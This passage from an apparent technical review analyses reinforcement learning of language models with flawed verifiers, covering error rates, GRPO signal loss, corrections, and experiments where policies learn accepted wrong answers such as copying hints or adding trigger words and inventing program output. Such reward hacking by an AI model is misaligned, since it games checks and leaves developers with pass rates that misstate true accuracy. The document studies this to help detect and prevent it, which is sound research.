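These attacks show what the tests permit, but an agent trying to solve the issue will submit fewer such patches. Rajan therefore also examined training data for coding agents, selected to include only patches that had passed their tests. In the SWE-smith dataset, a model reviewer judged 6.9% of 873 patches that differed from the reference fix to be wrong. The share was 5.4% in data from R2E-Gym and 2.3% in a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. No person checked these judgements.

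Tests can also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks where their own new tests required behaviour specific to the reference patch, and that they revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. OpenAI audited 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions, though it had chosen tasks on which models performed inconsistently. Tests written by language models seem especially prone to this error. Of the tests Rajan generated to block wrong patches, 61.9% also rejected the reference fix.

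Language models used as verifiers often accept too many wrong answers, but some reject too many correct ones. The MATH-500 error rates in the table come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), as reported by Gupta and Joshi. The remaining figures come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025), which tested three reward models on correct answers and on copies with altered numbers or added bugs. The last column is Youden's index, J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates.

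| Verifier | Task | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Grade-school math | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | Grade-school math | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

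Altered copies may be easier or harder to spot than a policy's own mistakes, so the reward models' error rates could be different in training. These rates can also change as the policy changes. Some false positives are far more common on answers containing phrases that the policy may learn to produce.

### What the pass rate measures when the verifier errs

Let a be the policy's true accuracy on a problem, and write FPR and FNR for the two error rates. Correct answers make up a share a of the rollouts and pass with probability 1 − FNR. Wrong answers make up the rest and pass with probability FPR. The expected pass rate, q, is therefore

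q = FPR × (1 − a) + (1 − FNR) × a = FPR + J × a

where J = 1 − FPR − FNR. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0. If J is negative, wrong answers pass more often than correct ones.

Suppose the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so that J is 0.85. The pass rate is then 5% for a policy that is always wrong and 90% for one that is always right. A training curve that levels off at 90% could therefore come from a policy that already answers every question correctly.

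The same algebra gives the training signal. A correct answer receives an average reward of 1 − FNR. Subtracting the overall average reward q leaves J(1 − a) for a correct answer and −Ja for a wrong one, compared with 1 − a and −a under a perfect verifier. Comparing answers within a group therefore cancels the reward that every answer gets from false positives and leaves the original signal multiplied by J.

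This is the whole effect in Dr. GRPO, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. As El Mansouri and colleagues show, the expected update keeps its direction and shrinks by the factor

J × √(a(1 − a)) / √(q(1 − q))

The table applies these formulas to the example.

| True accuracy | Pass rate | Passes that are wrong | Failures that are correct | GRPO signal compared with a perfect verifier |
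|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% | 0.1% | 36% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| 95% | 85.8% | 0.3% | 67% | 53% |

On the hardest problems, most rewarded answers are wrong because the policy produces so many more wrong answers than correct ones. The verifier's errors also hide the lack of signal. When the policy is 1% accurate, the flawed verifier gives all eight answers the same reward in 62% of groups, compared with 92% for a verifier that makes no errors. But in about four-fifths of the groups with mixed rewards, none of the eight answers is correct, so training reinforces an arbitrary wrong answer.

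Late in a run, false negatives cause more of the damage. GRPO penalizes failures most heavily when they are rare, and when the policy is 95% accurate, two-thirds of the failures are correct answers that the verifier rejected, so many of the largest penalties fall on correct solutions. Even if the policy were always right, 57% of groups of eight answers would contain a rejection. Filters such as DAPO's would keep these groups, although they provide no useful training signal.

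The average update still favours correct answers in both cases, since J is positive. But the policy learns from a limited number of groups, and averaging out the errors takes more groups as the signal shrinks.

### Learning, drift or collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where many such updates lead. Their mean-field analysis replaces randomly sampled groups with their average effect and treats training as continuous, which lets one equation describe a policy's accuracy on a problem. On average, the advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/√(q(1 − q)). In the simplest case, where the policy chooses between one correct and one wrong answer, accuracy changes at the rate

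da/dt = η J a²(1 − a)² / √(q(1 − q))

where η is the learning rate. One factor of a(1 − a) reflects how often the policy samples each kind of answer, and the other reflects how far a change in its parameter shifts its accuracy.

Every term except J is positive while accuracy is between 0 and 100%, so the sign of J determines whether accuracy rises or falls. If J is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100% however noisy the verifier is. If J is negative, accuracy falls towards zero. If J is zero, the average update is zero and accuracy drifts at random, with smaller fluctuations in larger groups. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow learning without changing where it ends.

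The slowdown can be severe near the end of training. Without false negatives, the rewards become nearly identical as the policy approaches perfection. Their standard deviation shrinks, so dividing by it amplifies the signal from the few remaining mistakes, and the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. With false negatives, some correct answers still fail, so the standard deviation stays well above zero and the amplification stops growing. The share of wrong answers then falls only as 1/t. Cutting the remaining mistakes to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as much training without false negatives and ten times as much with them. The paper's rule of thumb, that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed, is therefore too optimistic late in a run with false negatives.

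To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. They flipped each verdict independently at fixed rates and measured accuracy on 594 other problems with the original tests. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy. Each result averages five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Final accuracy |
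|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction around J = 0 is clear, but the software also gave zero reward to answers that ran too long, which would have lowered the effective J further and may have contributed to the collapse at J = −0.1. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up with clean training.

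The two runs with a J of 0.3 show that J alone does not determine the speed. The run with false negatives did better, and the general equation explains this better than the late-stage theory of Rad and colleagues. They present the result as support for their theory, but the theory predicts the opposite, because false negatives slow the final approach. At 13% accuracy, a 70% false-positive rate makes most verdicts passes, and their standard deviation stays high. A 70% false-negative rate makes passes rare, which lowers the standard deviation, so the equation gives that run a signal about 2.3 times as strong. With groups of only eight, many of which would be silent, the ratio is closer to 1.2. False positives should therefore do more harm when accuracy is low, and false negatives when it is high.

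### Why noise experiments disagree

Plesner and colleagues found much smaller losses than this. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems and scored it on 90 others by the share of unit tests passed. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they decided at random whether to flip the results of the entire group. The average score late in training was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 with 20% of groups flipped, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. The difference at 20% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

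Flipping individual rollouts did more damage than flipping whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 with individual flips and to 0.891 with group flips, although only two runs tested individual flips. Both kinds of noise have a J of 0.8, but they affect a group differently. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage without changing its size, so at a 10% rate the average update keeps 80% of its strength. A silent group also stays silent, because all passes become all failures. Flipping individual rollouts changes which ones look better, creates contrast in groups that should have none, and raises the standard deviation. With pass-or-fail rewards and a policy that is right 90% of the time, the formula above gives a signal of only 62%.

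Real verifier errors may fall between these extremes. Gupta and Joshi cite another study by Xin, which found that an answer checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight, though the difficulty of the problems may explain some of this. The survey also reports results from Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for whole questions while training with PPO. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. As expected, it did not learn at 50%, where J is zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J was still 0.4.

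El Mansouri and colleagues flipped individual verdicts during training with Dr. GRPO, and final scores fell by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points. Qwen3-0.6B scored 74.3% on grade-school problems without flipped verdicts, 69.4% with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, and 48.4% with 40% false positives and 50% false negatives. On the harder MATH problems, 30% false positives and 40% false negatives lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B's by 27.4.

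Some of these losses come from the training setup. When the number of steps is fixed, slower learning gives a lower final score. A KL penalty can make the loss permanent, because the policy settles where the push from rewards balances the penalty's pull towards the reference model, and a smaller J weakens only the push. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the resulting accuracy is strictly lower with noise, and Rad and colleagues' analysis has the same balance point when it includes a KL penalty. The runs also left out GRPO's clipping rule, and Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. None of this explains why two models lost such different amounts at the same error rates.

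A model's existing tendencies can even matter more than the verifier's verdicts. The survey cites an experiment in which random rewards, with a J of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the cause, but results from Qwen models on older mathematics tests are only weak evidence that a noisy verifier is harmless.

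Cai and colleagues tested errors that depended on how the policy wrote its answer. Their simulated verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% in riskier ones, such as decimals or answers without the expected box. J was therefore 0.75 for standard formats and 0.35 for riskier ones, so the theory for random errors would predict improvement. Instead, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six mathematics tests fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after. The experiment does not isolate the reason, but it shows that a positive J does not guarantee improvement when errors depend on the form of the answer.

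### Wrong answers in the answer key

A reference answer can be wrong even when the program that compares answers works perfectly. Suppose the key for the divisor problem says 20 instead of 24. Every correct answer now fails, so the false-negative rate on this problem is 100% and J is minus the share of wrong answers that say 20. If the policy never answers 20, every answer fails, so the groups give no training signal and the bad key only wastes computing power. If 20 is the policy's most common mistake, J is well below zero, and training reinforces that mistake each time the problem comes up. Random flips tend to offset each other over repeated visits, but a wrong key always pushes training in the same direction.

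In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang studied this harmful case by using wrong answers from a model's own attempts as the references. Gupta and Joshi report that replacing 10% of the references lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. The trained models also did worse than the original model when they had several attempts per problem. While preparing the data, Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong references were correct. These had been marked wrong because the original keys were incomplete or the comparison had failed. An experiment that missed this would understate the harm from bad references.

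Their title seems to contradict *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, but in that paper Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up and did not test errors that persist. A developer who knows that 10% of verdicts are wrong can't tell which result applies without also knowing whether the errors persist.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, it is possible to adjust each reward so that it is right on average. The backward correction replaces the verifier's reward r with

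(r − FPR) / J

In the example with 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, an accepted answer would receive a reward of 1.118 and a rejected one −0.059. The average reward would be exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The correction doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable, and dividing by a small J magnifies their random variation.

This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because it shifts and rescales all the rewards and the advantage formula removes both changes. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace GRPO's standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors, or use Dr. GRPO instead. Dr. GRPO removes the shift but keeps the rescaling, so using one pair of error rates for the whole run multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This has much the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty, so ordinary tuning might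 produce some of the reported gains.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated each reward model's error rates from 20% of the training problems. With Dr. GRPO, their largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B on grade-school mathematics, from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, two models gained 1.5 and 0.1 points. They also ran GRPO with the simple correction, which the formula cancels, so it should not have changed training. In one case, however, accuracy was 72.8% with the correction and 76.5% without it. They read this as evidence that the simple correction is harmful, but by their own algebra it looks more like variation between runs, which suggests caution about the smaller gains.

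The forward correction of Cai and colleagues needs only the false-negative rate. It gives each accepted answer a weight of FNR and each rejected one a weight of FNR − 1, or +0.1 and −0.9 in the example. For correct answers these weights average to zero, because the verifier accepts nine for every one it rejects. For wrong answers they average to −J. The policy therefore learns by making wrong answers less likely, and the update points in the right direction on average without dividing by J.

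To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. With a real rule-based checker, this raised average scores on six mathematics tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models. With the simulated errors that depended on format, the backward correction raised the score from 17.6% to 31.2%, and the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. The backward correction was more sensitive to bad estimates, especially overestimates, which make the estimated J too small.

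Neither method can repair a wrong answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's data even with the true error rates, and that only rechecking the references helped. The corrections assume that J is positive, which may well be true on average across the dataset. But J is negative on a problem whose key contains the policy's most common mistake, and a correction based on the average still pushes the policy towards that mistake.

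## Why accepted wrong answers can gain ground during training

In the theory of random errors, every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, so correct answers prevail as long as J is positive. But real verifier errors are often systematic. For example, a hedged solution that ends on 24 always passes a last-number check, so it earns the same reward as a correct one. Whether such an answer gains or loses ground against correct answers depends on how training divides probability among answers with equal rewards.

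### Training as a filter

The simplest possibility is that training removes the rejected answers and leaves the accepted ones in their original proportions. This is what happens at the optimum of an objective with a KL penalty, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The policy that scores highest on this objective gives each answer y the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

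Here π₀ is the starting model, r(y) is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the odds between any two of them do not change. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches the starting model restricted to accepted answers, which Dymetman (2026) calls the filtered model in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*.

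Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers to a problem are correct, 5% are wrong but pass the verifier, and the other 75% fail.

| | Starting model | Optimum with β = 0.3 | Optimum as β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 72% | 80% |
| Wrong but accepted | 5% | 18% | 20% |
| Rejected | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Hacked share | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Correct answers and accepted wrong answers have both become four times as common, so the hacked share (the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong) has not changed. The pass rate ends up 20 points above true accuracy, but the two have risen together throughout. If training only filters, true accuracy on a problem can't fall while its pass rate rises. Filtering is a useful baseline because such a fall shows that training did something more.

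The baseline applies to each problem separately. Suppose a model passes an easy problem 80% of the time, always correctly, and a hard one 20% of the time, with half of those passes wrong. Over both problems, 10% of its accepted answers are wrong. After perfect filtering, it always passes both, and 25% of its accepted answers are wrong, although neither problem's hacked share has changed. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, calculated that this effect alone would raise the pooled hacked share by 5.7 percentage points in their experimental setting, so they average the shares of the individual problems instead.

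### Why the more common answer pulls ahead

Some developers leave out the KL penalty. Without it, a policy that always gives an accepted wrong answer scores just as well as one that is always right, and which of the two emerges depends on the course of training.

A small penalty may not be enough to prevent this, because a real network can't represent the filtered model exactly. Dymetman gives an example with three accepted answers and two rejected ones. One policy passes 93% of the time and keeps the accepted answers in their original proportions. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. When β is small enough, the concentrated policy scores higher on the objective, because the extra five points of pass rate outweigh the penalty. Dymetman's concern is the loss of variety among correct answers, but the argument depends only on which answers pass.

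The training updates also favour some accepted answers over others. Imagine that each answer to a problem has its own adjustable score, or logit, and that probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Plain gradient ascent on the pass rate V changes the logit of answer y at the rate π_y(r_y − V), where π_y is its current probability. For two accepted answers, this gives

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

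When the verifier accepts both a correct and a wrong answer, the more common one gains probability over the other, because the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) makes the same point using a toy problem with two rewarded actions. Policy-gradient training scales each action's update by its current probability, while maximum-likelihood training on both actions does not.

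In the example above, this drift favors the correct answer, which starts out four times as common as the accepted wrong one. Solving the equations shows that the hacked share falls from 20% to about 2% by the time the pass rate reaches 99%. If the model instead starts out right 5% of the time and wrong but accepted 20% of the time, the hacked share rises from 80% to about 98%. As the pass rate climbs from 25% to 99%, true accuracy first rises from 5% to about 7%, then falls to 2%. Filtering would have raised true accuracy to about 20%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the policy moves along this path, but with large groups and a single problem it does not change the path.

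The formula compares individual answers, not totals. If the model has ten different correct solutions with a probability of 2% each and one accepted wrong answer with a probability of 5%, the wrong answer becomes more likely relative to each correct one, even though correct solutions are four times as common in total. This example exaggerates the problem because similar solutions in a real network share parameters and tend to become more likely together, but a wrong answer that always takes the same form may still have an advantage over correct solutions that vary.

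Small groups add randomness. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a simulation in which the policy started with equal probabilities on three correct outputs. GRPO amplified whichever output random sampling happened to favour, until one had taken over. Rare answers are especially disadvantaged because an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight. Whenever it is missing from a group with both passes and failures, it falls behind the accepted answers that did appear. Lochab and colleagues conclude that an answer much rarer than one in G, where G is the group size, can't realistically recover. This would eliminate a rare accepted error, but also a rare correct solution once an accepted error dominates.

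Rad and colleagues analyzed random errors and found the same winner-take-all competition, but only among correct answers, because wrong ones earn less on average when J is positive. A wrong answer that always passes earns no less than a correct one, so it can compete with correct answers.

### When reward rises and true accuracy falls

Moya and colleagues worked out what happens when a network's parameters affect many answers and problems at once. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so the pass rate p is made up of correct answers and accepted wrong ones. If q is the hacked share, true accuracy is p(1 − q), and it changes at the rate

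(1 − q) × (change in p) − p × (change in q)

The first part is the gain in true accuracy from more answers passing. The second is the loss from a larger share of those answers being wrong. If a policy has a pass rate of 50% and a hacked share of 20%, its true accuracy is 40%. If the pass rate rises by one point and the hacked share stays the same, true accuracy rises by 0.8 points. True accuracy would fall only if the hacked share also rose by more than 1.6 points. A growing hacked share is therefore not enough for reward hacking. Moya and colleagues prove that reward will rise while accuracy falls during a training run if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some moment.

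Their next result gives the conditions for the hacked share to grow. Let s_G be the average direction in which the parameters would have to move to make correct answers more likely, s_H the same for accepted wrong answers ("hacks"), and s_N the same for rejected answers. Under plain gradient ascent on the pass rate, the log-odds of the hacked share change at the rate

d/dt log(q/(1 − q)) = p(1 − p) [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² ]

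Whether accepted wrong answers gain ground depends on the sign of the bracket. Its second term, hack bias, arises because accepted wrong answers contribute to the update in proportion to their share of all accepted answers. This term is never negative, and it can reinforce itself because a larger hacked share makes it stronger if the directions stay the same.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, measures whether the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted wrong answers over correct ones. Suppose the verifier is a language model that accepts confident answers too readily. Rejected answers sound hesitant, correct ones sound fairly sure, and accepted wrong ones sound completely certain. Learning to favour correct answers over rejected ones then makes the policy sound more confident, which also moves it towards the accepted wrong answers, so leakage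 is positive. If correct answers instead show more working than rejected ones, and accepted wrong answers show none, learning to show more working moves the policy away from the accepted wrong answers. Leakage is then negative and can outweigh hack bias.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar effect for traits of answers. In a simulation with GRPO, the reward depended only on an answer's quality, but a trait that tended to accompany good quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. A confident tone could spread in the same way, and wrong answers that pass because they sound confident could then become more common too.

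In the special case of the single problem with one logit per answer, hack bias is 2q and leakage is −1. The hacked share then grows only if it is already above 50%, which matches the rich-get-richer rule. When answers share parameters, the threshold can be at any share, and sometimes there is no threshold.

### Testing the growth conditions

Moya and colleagues first tested this on simulated contextual bandits, tasks in which the policy picks one answer to each problem from a fixed list. Each of the eight problems had 16 correct answers, 16 accepted wrong ones and 16 rejected ones, and all eight problems shared four parameters. This setup was small enough to calculate every probability and gradient exactly. The pass rate always started at two-thirds and rose during training. The researchers varied the starting hacked share to change hack bias, and the features of the rejected answers to change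 leakage.

| Starting hacked share | Hack bias at the start | Leakage at the start | True accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | −1 | Rose |
| 30% | 1.2 | −1 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1 | Fell |
| 30% | 1.2 | +1 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 30% | 1.2 | −3 | Rose |

True accuracy eventually fell only in the three cases where hack bias and leakage summed to more than zero at the start. With leakage at −1, the threshold was a hacked share of 25%, half the threshold for a single problem with separate logits. The last two rows started with the same pass rate and hacked share as the second row and differed only in the answers that the verifier rejected. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore not enough to predict whether that share will rise or fall. The first three rows had the same outcomes when a small neural network replaced the four shared parameters.

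They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule in the prompt. A correct answer has all twelve digits right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and at least one error in the other ten, so copying the hint always passed despite being wrong. The researchers prepared the model with examples of correct, hint-copying and rejected answers, then ran GRPO without a KL penalty for 20 steps, using 320 rollouts in total. They repeated the experiment with a second mixture of examples, and the figures after training are averages over five runs.

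| Examples used to prepare the model (correct / hint-copying / rejected) | Pass rate | True accuracy | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 30% / 40% | 69.5% → 99.4% | 30.5% → 2.2% | 56.2% → 97.8% |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 80.5% → 98.8% | 31.2% → 0.5% | 61.2% → 99.5% |

Moya and colleagues pool the hacked share over all problems, so filtering could in principle explain part of its rise, but not the fall in true accuracy, which filtering never lowers while pass rates rise. The experiment was close to a worst case, however, because the researchers had taught the model the trick beforehand, accepted wrong answers already outnumbered correct ones when GRPO began, and one simple habit was enough to pass every problem. It therefore does not show whether a rare accepted error would spread.

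The theory describes continuous, exact gradient ascent, while real training uses sampled groups, finite steps and optimisers such as Adam, which rescales the update for each parameter. In the bandit, finite steps stayed within about 0.01 of the theory, but they still used exact gradients. The growth condition also holds only for the current policy, since the directions change as the policy learns. It describes averages over all problems, so individual problems can move the other way. If the verifier also rejects some correct answers, the hacked share of accepted answers follows the same rule, but true accuracy also includes the rejected correct answers, whose frequency can change separately. Calculating hack bias or leakage requires knowing which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that this can't, in general, be determined from the training record, and they propose a correction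 based on outside audits.

### When many problems accept the same wrong answer

Li and colleagues studied what happens when a policy gives the same wrong answer to many problems and the verifier accepts it on some but rejects it on others. Because the policy uses the same parameters for all of these problems, an update on one changes the answer's probability on the rest.

The simplest version of their theory needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose that the policy gives the wrong answer equally often on every problem, that every problem has the pass rate V, and that an update on one problem carries over equally to all the others. Before any scaling, the wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V on problems that accept it and −V on problems that reject it. If a fraction u of the problems accept it, the total push is proportional to

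u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Training makes a wrong answer more likely when the share of problems on which the verifier accepts it is larger than the pass rate. At a pass rate of 40%, an answer accepted on 70% of problems becomes more likely, and one accepted on 10% becomes less likely. Once the pass rate reaches 80%, both become less likely. An accepted error could therefore become more common early in a run and less common later, if the model still produces some correct answers.

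The verifier's false-positive rate does not appear in this formula. Two verifiers with the same rate could have opposite effects if one accepts the same wrong answer on every problem and the other accepts a different wrong answer on each. Counting problems is only a rough guide, because the full theory weights each problem in proportion to how often the policy gives the wrong answer there and how strongly an update there carries over. If the policy rarely gives the answer on problems where the verifier rejects it, training on those problems can do little to make it less likely.

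### The multiplication experiment

To test this, Li and colleagues trained a very small transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, on the 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9. Its answer could be any two-digit string from 00 to 99, so they could calculate the exact probability of every answer at every step. On each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong string, so its false-positive rate was always 1 in 99. They varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong string, from one to all 64. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples that included some of the accepted wrong strings, which gave it a true accuracy of about 44% and a hacked share of about 13%.

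Training then ran for 400 steps, with ten runs for each setting. The researchers chose the smallest step size that came within 0.1 points of the best pass rate, without looking at correct answers, as a developer would have to. When every problem accepted a different wrong string, the hacked share fell to 2.5% and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong string, the hacked share averaged 16.0% and true accuracy was 84.0%. Across those ten runs, the final hacked share ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median of 11% was below the starting level.

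The chosen step size made a large difference, as the results with the Adam optimiser show.

| Step size | Change in hacked share, each wrong string accepted on one problem | Change in hacked share, same wrong string accepted on all 64 | Final pass rate, same string on all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 points | −5.1 points | 99.7% |
| 0.001 (chosen) | −10.2 points | +2.8 points | 100% |
| 0.003 | −9.8 points | +60.0 points | 100% |
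| 0.01 | +21.0 points | +86.9 points | 100% |

The hacked share always ended higher when all the problems accepted the same wrong string than when each accepted a different one. Whether the share rose or fell from its starting level depended on the step size, but the final pass rates in the last column barely reflect this. The theory does not explain why the largest steps amplified even the wrong strings that only one problem accepted. Sharing parameters across problems can't be the reason, because something similar happened when the policy had separate parameters for each problem.

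Other training methods produced clearer reversals. With GRPO and groups of eight, the hacked share fell by 10.3 points when each problem accepted a different wrong string and rose by 66.3 points when they all accepted the same one. By interpolation, the share began to rise when about 27% of the problems accepted the same string. With plain gradient ascent, the policy eventually gave the shared wrong answer every time, so its true accuracy was zero.

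A control experiment supports the claim that shared parameters caused the pattern. Li and colleagues gave each of the 64 problems its own copy of the network, all starting from the same weights. The number of problems that accepted the same wrong string then made little difference. Even when all 64 accepted it, the hacked share fell by 9.0 points and true accuracy reached 95.9%.

Another control used the same starting model throughout and varied only which problems accepted a particular wrong string. That model initially gave the string about equally often on all 64 problems. The policy with shared parameters suppressed the string whenever any problem rejected it, even if half of them accepted it. In the main experiment, the preparatory training had concentrated each wrong string on the problems that accepted it. When a quarter of the problems accepted a string, those problems accounted for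 68% of the model's total probability of giving it, so training on the other problems discouraged it much less.

A KL penalty pulled the policy back towards filtering, as the theory predicts, but this did not always help. The penalty preserves the starting mix of accepted answers, even when training would have improved it. When each problem accepted a different wrong string, ordinary training suppressed these strings. A strong penalty (β = 0.3) prevented this suppression, and true accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

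### Which verifier errors to fix

If repeated errors are more dangerous than scattered ones, a developer with limited time should fix them first. Li and colleagues tested this with a verifier that accepted two wrong strings on each of 64 problems, one that was the same on every problem and one that was different on each. One fix made the verifier reject the repeated string, and the other made it reject the 64 different strings. Each fix removed 64 errors, so counting the verifier's remaining mistakes would not distinguish them.

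At the step size chosen by the selection rule, true accuracy was 98.7% after removing the repeated string and 90.9% after removing the scattered strings. At three times that step size, the gap grew from 8 points to 38 (95% interval 22 to 55). The pass rate was at least 97.3% in every case, so it would not have shown which fix was better.

The 38-point figure comes from the larger step size, and only part of it is due to shared parameters. A policy with separate parameters for each problem also did 6 points better with the repeated string removed, because the starting model gave the two kinds of string different probabilities. If the two effects add up, sharing accounts for about 32 points at the larger step size. At the chosen step size it accounts for about 2, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment.

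The theory also explains the general pattern better than it predicts individual cases. Li and colleagues compared its predictions with the exact effect that other problems had on the odds of the wrong answer relative to the correct one. The full version predicted the direction correctly for 93% of averages over problems, but for only 70% of individual problems. The simpler formula was right for 53% of individual problems, which is close to chance. Effects that the theory leaves out were about as large as the one it describes.

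It is also unclear how much of this applies to large language models. In the multiplication task, a repeated error is the same two digits. In a language model, it would more often be a habit, such as copying a hint, that produces different text on each problem. The theory could cover such habits because it depends on whether updates on one problem carry over to others, not on whether the text matches. The rapid spread of hint-copying in the experiment by Moya and colleagues is consistent with this. Li and colleagues suggest that experiments on larger models may disagree because of differences in how widely problems accept the same error, but they have not measured this in any language model.

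## Experiments with flawed verifiers

Developers rarely know which of the answers a verifier accepts are wrong, so it is hard to predict whether those wrong answers will spread during training. Five studies from 2026 avoid this problem by training policies on a flawed verifier's verdicts and scoring the same policies with a more reliable verifier. Their results range from almost complete collapse to no measurable harm.

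### Errors planted in arithmetic training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such answers perfectly, so the researchers could introduce one error at a time into the training verifier and still measure true accuracy. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect verifier.

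Some of the planted errors were random, and others depended on a property of the answer. One verifier rejected correct answers that used a common equation format. Another accepted any answer within 10% of the right value, and two more accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The table gives true accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
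| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with common formatting | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

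The random errors and the formatting error mostly delayed learning, although OLMo3-7B ended 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random. A policy can escape the formatting error by formatting its answers differently. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo3-7B learned to fool the language detector, and both then got better at the sums.

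With the verifier that accepted near misses, true accuracy rose and then levelled off too low. By about step 50, nearly all of the policy's wrong answers were close enough to pass, so the pass rate alone would have suggested complete success. Almost every group then contained only passing answers, which meant that the loss of validity had also caused a loss of contrast.

When the trigger word was "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off. When it was "python", the policy wrote something like a Python program and then made up the program's output, and accuracy collapsed. The pattern was the same across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

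### Why some triggers cause collapse

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. It is the average advantage that answers containing a trigger t would have under the true verifier:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y)

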